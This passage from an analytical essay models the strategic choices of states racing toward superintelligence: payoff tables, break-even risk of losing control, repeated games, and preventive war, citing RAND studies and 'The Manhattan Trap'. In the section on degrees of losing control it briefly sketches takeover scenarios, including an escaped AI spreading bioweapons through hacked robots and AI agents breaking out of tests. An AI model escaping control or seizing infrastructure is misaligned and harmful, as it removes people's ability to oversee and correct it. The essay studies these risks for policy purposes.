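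- If loss of control is costly enough, both states pause.
- If it is not, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, there is an assurance game.
- There is also a region in which the leader pauses while the laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, races on.

The last outcome is easy to miss if the rivals are assumed to be equal. In this model, a leader can pause and still win if its lead outweighs the handicap of pausing. Its pause is therefore a smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence altogether. Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller prize for winning makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, as does moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

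### Who decides, and on what estimates

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Abraham and her colleagues assume that governments set priorities and companies follow them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms instead. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A government might therefore prefer mutual restraint while its firms race anyway. Its preference may have little effect until it changes the firms' incentives by regulating resources or consolidating the industry. In the model, such measures can improve welfare in some circumstances.

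Leaders' payoffs may also differ from their countries'. One commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A 75-year-old president might therefore accept a risk that a 20-year-old voter would not.

Agreement about the risks is an even bigger assumption. Suppose one government believes p is 0.3 and q is 0.4, which puts it in the assurance game, while the other believes they are 0.1 and 0.2. The second government will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, since on its own estimates racing yields −10 and holding back yields −30. Governments could honestly disagree about the risks. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys in which between 38 and 51.4 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as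 bad as extinction. Those are opinions about a technology that doesn't exist, and a government could reasonably reject them.

Each state may also believe that it is the more careful developer, though at most one can be right. Shared ruin then no longer cancels out in Tan's model. If a state gives itself a 90 per cent chance of keeping control and its rival 70 per cent, and ruin means a loss of 100 points, its expected loss from ruin is 10 points if it goes first and 30 if its rival does. That difference gives it 20 points of extra incentive to go first, and the incentive grows as ruin gets worse.

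### Playing more than once

A race to superintelligence would take years, and rivals could respond to each other along the way. In many repeated games this makes cooperation possible, because a state that cheats can expect to be punished later. Cooperation breaks down if both sides know which round is the last. Neither would fear punishment after that round, so both would cheat in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

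AGI adds a complication, since its arrival ends the game and nobody knows when that will be. Abraham and her colleagues therefore extend their model to a series of rounds, each of which has a chance of passing without AGI. Call that chance n. In the meantime countries earn returns on ordinary AI. Let R be a country's return per round when both stay at baseline, and T its return when it accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

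((1 − n)/n) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R − T.

The term in square brackets is the net gain from accelerating alone in the single-round game. Suppose it is 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of passing without AGI, caution needs to yield only about 1.1 points more per round than accelerating alone. At 50 per cent, it needs to yield 10 more, so caution is easier to sustain when AGI is further away.

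Countries can also agree to stay at baseline until one of them cheats, after which they all accelerate permanently. This can work when AGI is far off and mutual caution is better for them in the meantime than mutual acceleration. But the threat does little to deter cheating that the other side can't see. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes detection in a model of when states break an agreement. It sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of catastrophe at 0. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0 and a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If rivals detect cheating at once, the state that cheats has about even odds of winning, and cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, so the agreement holds. If that state can build a secret lead that raises its odds to 90 per cent, cheating is worth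 1.44, more than keeping the agreement, even though the risk of catastrophe is the same.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, gives a less hopeful account of repetition. It starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Root and Abraham's team disagree about whether repetition helps, but both find that cooperation becomes easier to support once the shared danger is large enough.

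### Gains from ordinary AI

Small, steady returns on ordinary AI can also work against restraint, because they can outweigh a large danger that is probably some way off. Suppose the term in square brackets is −10, so that the shared loss outweighs the advantage of going first and mutual caution would be stable in a single round. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of passing without AGI, a country that earned 1.2 points more per round by accelerating alone would still accelerate.

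The simple example shows the same thing if any state that races gains an extra 30 points from the products, medicines and weapons it develops along the way. In the second and third tables, racing alone now yields 70, more than the 60 from mutual restraint. Joining a racer yields 20 in the second table and −10 in the third, both better than the −30 from holding back while the other state races. Both games have become prisoner's dilemmas, although p and q have not changed.

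If states could earn those 30 points without racing, every number in the tables would rise by 30 and no choice would change. States' choices therefore depend heavily on whether a country can get most of AI's benefits while staying out of the race to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* is optimistic about this because it expects a superintelligence project to need the largest datacentres, which should distinguish it from most civilian work. But it acknowledges that the distinction could blur if developers learn to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduce the computing power a project needs.

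## How bad is losing the race compared with losing control?

In the payoff tables above, a rival's victory is worth 0 and loss of control is worth −100, but a government might assign different values. A government that sees defeat as a humiliation will take smaller risks to avoid it than one that sees defeat as the end of the nation. Two governments that agree about the technology can therefore make opposite decisions about whether to race.

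### What each loss could mean

How bad losing the race would be depends on how much power the rival gains. In a fairly mild case, a state whose rival builds superintelligence first might only become poorer and less influential than the rival, as Britain did beside the United States in the twentieth century. If the rival gained what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, it could dictate terms on trade or alliances, though the loser's nuclear weapons would still protect its homeland. With a strategic monopoly, the rival could replace the loser's government or rule its people directly, perhaps for good, and AI surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Many of the conquered may also die, as many did under the Conquistadors, whom Hendrycks and colleagues use as a comparison.

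Losing control comes in degrees too. AI agents might break out of a test and do some damage before people shut them down. That falls short of loss of control as defined here, because people recover. In a worse case, people survive but no longer decide anything important. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen without any revolt, if economies came to depend on AI as they now depend on power grids, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. The worst case is extinction. In one scenario they sketch, an escaped AI hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread bioweapons and then slowly rebuilds the world's infrastructure under its own control.

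Most people would presumably prefer a year of rogue hacking to permanent foreign rule, and foreign rule to extinction. Permanent subjection to a foreign government is harder to compare with permanent subjection to machines, though the foreign rulers would at least want some people, including themselves, to survive.

Some writers doubt that losing control would be so terrible. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the EA Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned AGI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people, and would more probably cooperate with them or avoid them. But its argument is based on how agents behave when each has power over the others, and a superintelligence might have almost nothing to fear from people.

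### The break-even risk

Suppose that a state faces a stark choice. If it holds back, its rival will certainly win with a controlled superintelligence, an outcome worth L. If it builds, it will certainly finish first, but with a chance p of losing control. Building is then worth (1 − p)W + pD on average, which is at least as good as L when

p ≤ (W − L)/(W − D).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the largest chance of losing control that the state would accept. It is the drop from victory to defeat divided by the drop from victory to catastrophe. With victory worth 100, it takes these values:

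| Value of defeat (L) | Catastrophe worth −100 | Catastrophe worth −1,000 | Catastrophe worth −10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| −80 | 90% | 16.4% | 1.8% |

The worse defeat looks, the more danger a state accepts. Lowering the value of defeat from 40 to −80, roughly the difference between a setback and subjugation, triples the break-even risk. Making catastrophe ten times worse cuts that risk by at least 80 per cent. A government that argues only about how bad its rival would be is therefore ignoring how bad catastrophe would be, which may matter more.

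The "enmity" in Armstrong and colleagues' model is the same as this break-even risk, so a team with an enmity of 0.4 would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of disaster to avoid certain defeat.

Real choices are seldom so stark, and a less certain defeat usually makes the gamble less attractive. Suppose defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe −100, so that the break-even risk is 50 per cent. If the rival had only a 20 per cent chance of winning when the state held back, and peace worth 60 would otherwise continue, the break-even risk would fall to 26 per cent. If holding back meant certain defeat but building gave the state only an even chance of finishing first, it would fall to 33 per cent. A careless rival raises the break-even risk. If the rival was sure to finish first when the state held back, but had a 30 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI, the state would accept a risk of up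 to 65 per cent, because holding back could also end in catastrophe.

### The case for dreading defeat

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness* that America must win the race to superintelligence. In one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he claims that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the EA Forum, he fears that a Chinese victory could lead to a stable, worldwide totalitarian regime. That stability would make defeat almost as bad as extinction. People have outlived many tyrants, but a tyrant whose police and soldiers were loyal machines might never face a mutiny, so the regime could last as long as humanity does.

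Aschenbrenner also worries about losing control. He thinks aligning superhuman AI will be difficult but probably doable, and he wants America to have a lead big enough to "cash in" part of it on safety work. In the formula, he sets L very low and expects a larger lead to reduce p, and he sees both as reasons to race. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China will not go to war to prevent an American victory and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety work. They see little sign of that willingness in the Trump administration.

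Hendrycks and colleagues describe and oppose similar reasoning. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. They write that if several powers risked "omnicide", the killing of everyone, rather than fall behind in AI, it would amount to global Russian roulette.

Taken literally, the slogan ranks defeat below death, so anyone who believed it would accept any risk of losing control to avoid defeat. But officials with much milder views could still accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. If victory is worth 100 and catastrophe −100, a state that values defeat at 80 would accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control in order to win. Officials who take that gamble may not dread the rival very much. They may simply not have considered how much worse extinction is than an ordinary disaster.

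The argument for fearing defeat less than loss of control is that defeat would leave most people alive and able to recover. Japan surrendered in 1945 and regained its independence in 1952. The loser of an AI race might also catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived. If the loser could steal the winner's AI within a year, it would be weak only for that year. But a winner who expected this would have good reason to use the year to stop others from catching up, so the loser's chance of recovery depends on how quickly a lead in AI could become lasting power over other countries.

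### Would a rival be able to dominate?

How bad losing the race would be for a nuclear power depends a lot on whether its deterrent would still work. The political scientist James Fearon thinks it would, and explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, because it could destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating the attacker's army. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where size and strength counted, and their competition since then to an auction, where each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about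 the outcome now matters at least as much as its strength, so a country defending its independence can bid very high, even against a rival that AI has made far richer.

To escape this, a state would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could do either. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and because nobody could rehearse the whole operation, he cannot see how an AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Cyberattacks on the enemy's command systems might disable them only for a while. The defender could also add decoys, or put missile submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a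 country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power should value defeat at well above zero. It might lose influence and marginal territory and have to spend heavily on its deterrent, but no foreign government would rule it. Raising the value of defeat, L, from 0 to 60 lowers the break-even risk from 50 to 20 per cent when catastrophe is worth −100. This would reassure countries without nuclear weapons only if they trusted a nuclear ally. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, so his argument is a reason to fear defeat less but not to fear losing control less. A government that accepted it would therefore have less reason to race.

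He admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail an enemy's leaders. He compares such speculation to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers, and the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all such work everywhere. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no particular reason to think that the decoys would fail.

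But governments act on what they believe, and they may not believe Fearon. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent will value defeat at 0 or −80 and take the risks that follow from that value. A sound deterrent would reassure its leaders only if they were confident that it would survive a technology nobody has seen.

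### Would the winner be in control?

Winning the race may be worth less than it looks. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that a state that built superintelligence would not control it. He writes in the subtitle of his essay *Control Inversion* that the AI agents people are racing to build "would absorb power, not grant it". His earlier *Keep the Future Human*, first published in 2023 and since revised, describes systems that could run hundreds of times faster than people, work with enormous amounts of information at once and form groups more effective than any human organisation.

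If he is right, p is close to 1, so there is almost no chance of W and the choice is between defeat and catastrophe. Even a government that valued defeat at −80, and so accepted a risk of up to 90 per cent, should hold back if the risk was 95 per cent. Only a government that thought defeat at least as bad as catastrophe would have a reason to go on.

Speed and scale don't prove that control is impossible. Alignment aims to build a superintelligence that won't try to thwart people, so it would avoid the situation Rendall and colleagues compare to small children trying to control an adult. Aguirre's conclusion could hold in a weaker form even if alignment worked. Officials who couldn't follow the AI's reasoning might approve one proposal after another until their approval was a formality. The state would have won the race, but victory might be worth 40 to it instead of 100. If defeat is worth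 0 and catastrophe −100, that lowers the break-even risk of catastrophe from 50 to 29 per cent.

The more powerful AI is, the worse it is to lose either the race or control. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that an AI that could overwhelm any army would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped. A government that fears defeat because superintelligence would be irresistible cannot consistently assume that its own soldiers and engineers could resist one that went wrong. If AI improved only gradually, other states could keep up with the leader, and coming second would harm them less. The argument for racing is therefore strongest if superintelligence is powerful enough to conquer a great power but easy to control.

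### Rulers and citizens

Defeat would affect a state's leaders and citizens differently. A ruling party that expects the victors to remove or execute its leaders may consider defeat as bad as extinction. Most citizens would probably survive a change of government, and some might welcome it. Suppose the leaders value defeat at −80 and the citizens value it at 40, while both value victory at 100 and catastrophe at −100. The leaders would accept up to a 90 per cent risk of losing control, and the citizens only up to 30 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent, the leaders will risk the lives of citizens who would rather lose the race. Fearon notes a similar difference in North Korea, where Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about ending his family's rule.

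*The Manhattan Trap* builds the rulers' ranking into its model of the state. It assumes a form of realism, the theory that states seek survival above all. Being at a rival's mercy is therefore a worst case, and so is extinction, since no state can exist without people. L then equals D and the break-even risk is 100 per cent, so a state that was otherwise sure to lose would take any chance of victory, however small. The paper acknowledges that human survival matters more than national security from humanity's point of view. Its assumption makes sense for a state as an institution, since either outcome could end it, but is much harder to defend for the people who live there.

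Citizens may also gain less from victory because, as *The Manhattan Trap* warns, it could make a coup at home far more likely. If Americans valued victory at 60 and defeat at 40, their break-even risk would be 12.5 per cent. People in other countries might have no reason to accept any risk. Brazilians who expected to be equally subordinate to Washington or Beijing would value either side's victory the same, so their break-even risk would be zero.

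Many people have risked death to resist foreign rule, but soldiers who do so usually hope that others will live on in freedom, and nobody would live on after human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. That suggests many take the danger seriously, though it doesn't show how they would rank extinction against rule from Beijing.

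### Three in a million

In a remark quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Arthur Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind by igniting the atmosphere with an atomic bomb. He would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of this happening, which makes sense only if catastrophe is about 333,000 times as far below victory as defeat is. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, catastrophe must be worth about −33 million.

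That number is reasonable given how many people could die. A three-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 24,000 deaths on average. A 10 per cent chance amounts to 800 million, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. Officials who accept a risk of 10 per cent or more would be accepting over 30,000 times the risk Compton would allow.

The atomic bomb was an easier case than AI in some ways. Germany had already been defeated, so cancelling the test would not have let the Nazis win, and physicists could calculate the danger.

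Hendrycks and colleagues want the accepted risk of losing control of AI to stay near Compton's limit of three in a million, but nobody can yet calculate that risk for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A government that adopted Compton's limit would need extreme confidence in safety before allowing a project, so for now the limit would be a ban in practice. A government that set its limit at 10 per cent could persuade itself to proceed on little more than a guess, because it would have no reliable way to tell a risk of 5 per cent from one of 20.

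## Why fear of dominance can lead to preventive war

If a government fears defeat more than it fears an uncontrollable AI, it can race, hold back, or attack the rival's project. It may attack even though a deal could spare both sides the harm of war, because the rival may be unable to make a promise that it would still have reason to keep once it has grown stronger.

### Promises a stronger state would break

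James Fearon, who doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful division of whatever they are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. One of his explanations was that states bluff about their strength and misjudge each other. Another was the commitment problem, in which two states would both gain from a deal but one will later have the power and motive to break it.

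Suppose two states dispute a region that will yield 1 point a year for ten years. Today the stronger state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. The winner would keep the region, and each side would lose 1 point by fighting. War now is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to the stronger state and 3 − 1 = 2 to its rival. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 6.5 and 3.5.

Now suppose both states know that next year, with nine years of income left, the rival's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 80 per cent. It could then get 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2 by fighting, so it won't settle for less. The declining state won't settle for less than the 6 it can get by fighting today. Together they want 12.2, but the region yields only 10. The rival can hand over the whole first year's income and promise to be generous afterwards, but both sides know that next year it will do better by breaking that promise. So the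 declining state attacks, although neither side has misjudged anything.

Robert Powell gave a general version of the condition in 2006. Bargaining breaks down if, from one round to the next, the amount the rising state could get by fighting grows by more than peace would save. In the example, it grows by 4.2 points, from 2 to 6.2, while peace saves the 2 points that would be lost in a war. If the rival's chance of winning had risen only to 40 per cent, the growth would have been 0.6 points, leaving room for a deal. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because two states can adjust to a gradual shift a little at a time.

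Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a teaching page, explains that once power has shifted, the states will settle rather than fight, because war would still harm both. The declining state attacks before the shift because it expects a bad settlement.

Superintelligence could make this problem extreme. If it gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, other states' chances of winning any later war might fall almost to zero within months. The owner would then have no reason beyond goodwill to keep a promise to treat them well, unless the two sides had found some assurance that would still hold after the change in power.

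Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argued in 2000 that strong states start major wars when they expect to decline, especially if they expect the decline to be deep and unavoidable. In his account, Germany's leaders wanted war in 1914 because they thought Russia would soon overtake them. Many historians put more weight on other causes. Copeland also argued that when there are only two great powers, even the somewhat weaker one may attack, since it has only one serious opponent to defeat. On this theory, either the United States or China could start a war over AI. Decline here means losing power relative to a rival, so China could be richer than ever and still decline if the United States had superintelligence.

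### When a strike is worth its cost

The payoffs used earlier give a simple rule for when a state should strike. Let V be the value to a state of tolerating its rival's project. As before, L is the value of defeat, D that of loss of control and p the chance of losing control, so

V = (1 − p)L + pD.

A strike has a chance s of working, which would restore the value of mutual restraint, S. If it fails, the state is left with V. Either way, the strike costs C. Striking is therefore worth sS + (1 − s)V − C, which is better than V when

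s(S − V) > C.

For pure fear of dominance, assume that the rival's AI is certain to obey, so that p = 0 and V = L. Let defeat be worth −20, somewhat worse than the 0 in the earlier tables. If mutual restraint is worth 60 and the strike has an even chance of working, its expected benefit is 0.5 × (60 + 20) = 40. The state gains by striking at any cost below 40. That limit changes a lot with the value of defeat and the chance of success:

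| Value of defeat (L) | 25% chance of success | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| −20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| −80 | 35 | 70 | 105 |

A government that expects permanent subjugation, valued at −80, would accept losses seven times as great to carry out the same strike as one that expects a setback, valued at 40.

The rival gets 100 if it wins and 60 if both sides hold back, so it would want to race even if the two governments shared all their intelligence and agreed on every number in the table. The fearful state could offer to pay it to stop. If the rival is otherwise certain to win, any payment worth between 40 and 80 points would leave both better off than letting it win. But the rival might take the money and continue in secret, or come back a year later, closer to success, and ask for more.

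### The RAND study of preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most direct study of this danger. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the study's four main variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable.

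The expected shift in power is most dangerous if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep them. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. It would have much less time if an AI rapidly improved itself. This argument applies Powell's condition to AI and adds that a rival's lead would have to last to be worth a war to prevent.

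How well an attack would work depends partly on how developers build AGI. If AGI requires a few enormous datacentres, an attacker might cripple the project by hitting them. The study suggests that dispersing and hardening datacentres, and building spare ones, would make a project less dependent on a few vulnerable sites, which lowers s in the strike rule.

The most important risk of a preventive attack is escalation, because an attacker that provokes a general war could suffer the same destruction it was trying to prevent. The study concludes that leaders might gamble on a preventive attack only if they believed both that the shift in power would leave them at the mercy of enemies determined to destroy them and that force could prevent that shift without causing a general war.

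Leaders must also judge what the rival would do with its new power. They may expect it to attack, or to make intolerable demands because it no longer fears a fight. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war, presumably in part because few people in Britain expected an American invasion. Relations between the United States and China today are worse, but neither government has to assume that the other wants to destroy it.

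After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude in both versions of their study that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which is surprising because much of the debate is about a lagging state bombing the leader's datacentres.

The strike rule suggests why the leader might be more dangerous than the laggard. Suppose a state already has a controlled superintelligence, worth 100 to it, and expects its rival to catch up, which would reduce that value to 60. If a strike had a 90 per cent chance of stopping the rival, it would be worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, almost as much as the 40 in the laggard's case. The leader may also lose much less by striking, because its AI could help it disrupt the rival's defences. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes how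 such a country might set millions of expert minds to work on missiles, drones and cyberattack, then launch a war of conquest before its rivals had AGI too. A laggard would have to attack a country that could still hit back, and would be acting on a forecast about technology nobody had yet seen.

The low overall probability may not apply to superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. A government might tolerate a rival that had AGI but not one about to gain a strategic monopoly. The estimate also comes from reasoning about scenarios, since no state has ever had AGI.

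Clark infers that leaders who become "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world, are more likely to consider attacking a rival that is close to it. He thinks this complicates the usual case for briefing leaders on AI, though he doesn't think it settles whether to keep them uninformed. For a government that fears only dominance, better information about AI's power lowers V and makes a strike look more worthwhile.

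### Why a case for racing is also a case for attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also count against racing. Advocates of the race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. If these assumptions are right, America's adversaries must see an American project as a threat to their existence, and may go to war to stop it.

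Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might race without a significant risk of war. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence could do, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. America might keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this is probably impossible at the scale required. Or its adversaries might expect to win, in which case the race is close and America could lose.

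An adversary would also have to act before the project was finished, because if it could still deter America afterwards, superintelligence would not have given America a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack "preemptive", though it would usually be called preventive.

A full American nuclear response would be as bad for the adversary as losing the race. But the paper argues that the adversary might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons, or possibly a few smaller nuclear weapons. Both sides would want to avoid all-out nuclear war, so American nuclear retaliation would not be certain. Conventional weapons could even make an attack more likely, because leaders might believe they could use them without provoking a full nuclear response.

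American advocates have given adversaries grounds for alarm. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A planner in Beijing or Moscow who took this literally would have to wonder whether their own country would be permanently in the Soviet Union's position.

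Advocates of racing therefore cannot count on their rivals to stand by, though an attack would not necessarily follow. A motive to strike increases the left-hand side of the strike rule, but leaders would still have to believe that the attack would work and that they could survive the response.

American leaders might also consider intervening. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to explore when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. Planning an exercise is far from deciding to attack, but Chinese officials can read the recommendation, and it may strengthen their own fear of American dominance.

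### What governments did about rivals' bombs

Nobody has fought over AGI, so the closest evidence comes from governments that watched a rival approach the atomic bomb.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Some people, including Bertrand Russell, wanted America to use its advantage while it lasted, but it did not attack. It had few bombs at first, the Red Army could have invaded Western Europe in response, and American intelligence thought the Soviets probably would not have a bomb until about 1953. America's restraint counts against the idea that a state will usually fight to keep a monopoly. But the monopoly of the 1940s was weaker than one on superintelligence might be, because American leaders could not expect a quick and easy victory.

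In the early 1960s the United States faced a similar decision about China's nuclear programme, which the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson have reconstructed from declassified records. President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb very seriously. In July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied air strikes and covert sabotage. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that America's nuclear superiority was so overwhelming that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack at that time.

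China tested its bomb a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. An attack on the plutonium facilities they had identified might therefore have started a war without stopping the test.

Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought an Iraqi bomb could threaten his small country's existence. He also wanted to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq had one large, visible reactor and no nuclear weapons, and it was already fighting Iran. Under the strike rule, Israel put a very low value on tolerating the programme and had a good chance of destroying its target with tolerable consequences.

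The strike destroyed its target but did not end the danger. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that it forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme. Within a decade, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. A state that bombed a rival's datacentres might likewise delay the rival's project but convince the rival that it needed superintelligence to be safe.

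Both decisions fit the strike rule, but suitable numbers are easy to choose once the outcome is known. In a broader comparison published in 2010, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined attacks and planned attacks on nuclear facilities from 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, countries they had fought before, highly autocratic countries and countries whose foreign policy interests differed sharply from their own. This supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on what leaders expect a rival to do once it is stronger.

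Neither China in 1964 nor Iraq in 1981 had nuclear weapons, but an attack on American or Chinese datacentres would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power. A planner considering such an attack would also lack a clear deadline, such as the fuelling of a reactor or a nuclear test.

### Reasons a fearful state might not strike

The risk of nuclear retaliation could easily outweigh the benefit of a strike. Suppose that the state would lose 10 points from the strike itself and a further 200 from a nuclear war. In the main example, where a strike is worthwhile if the expected loss is below 40 points, a risk of nuclear war above 15 per cent makes it a bad choice. If defeat is worth −80, the state would accept a risk of up to 30 per cent. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, so that defeat is worth 60, the same as peace, the state has nothing to gain from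 striking.

Leaders may hope to reduce this risk by hiding their involvement. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that everyone would notice a large missile strike, while the source of a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination could remain secret. Fear of dominance may therefore lead to covert action well before it leads to open war. The attacker still must consider what happens if the victim finds out or wrongly blames someone else.

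An attack might also fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, particularly as there is no obvious point at which to attack. Individual datacentres are vulnerable, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But stopping an AI programme spread across a superpower would be much harder than damaging a few buildings.

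Better protection would further reduce the temptation to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it. But this protection would take time to build, and a rival that saw its chance of a successful strike disappearing might act sooner, as Begin did before Osirak could start operating.

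The benefits of stopping a rival are uncertain too. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might prove unworkable. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the difficulties that already make it hard for one great power to defeat another decisively, and that preventive conflict is unlikely if policymakers agree. In the main example, if leaders see only a one-in-four chance that the rival's AI will bring dominance, and expect the present balance to continue otherwise, tolerating the project is worth 40 instead of −20, and a strike is worth at most 10.

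Hope of catching up has a similar effect. If leaders were certain that the rival would build a dominant AI, but thought they had an even chance of matching it in time, a strike would be worth at most 20. They might catch up by spying. CNAS recommends that America prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Doing so would be provocative but much safer than bombing China.

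The abstract of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, reposted by an Argentine military faculty, suggests that uncertainty could either make the pressure to act especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks. The outcome probably depends on whether leaders can safely wait for better information. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts cannot count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, and that secret cyberattacks could leave one side unaware of how weak it had become. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

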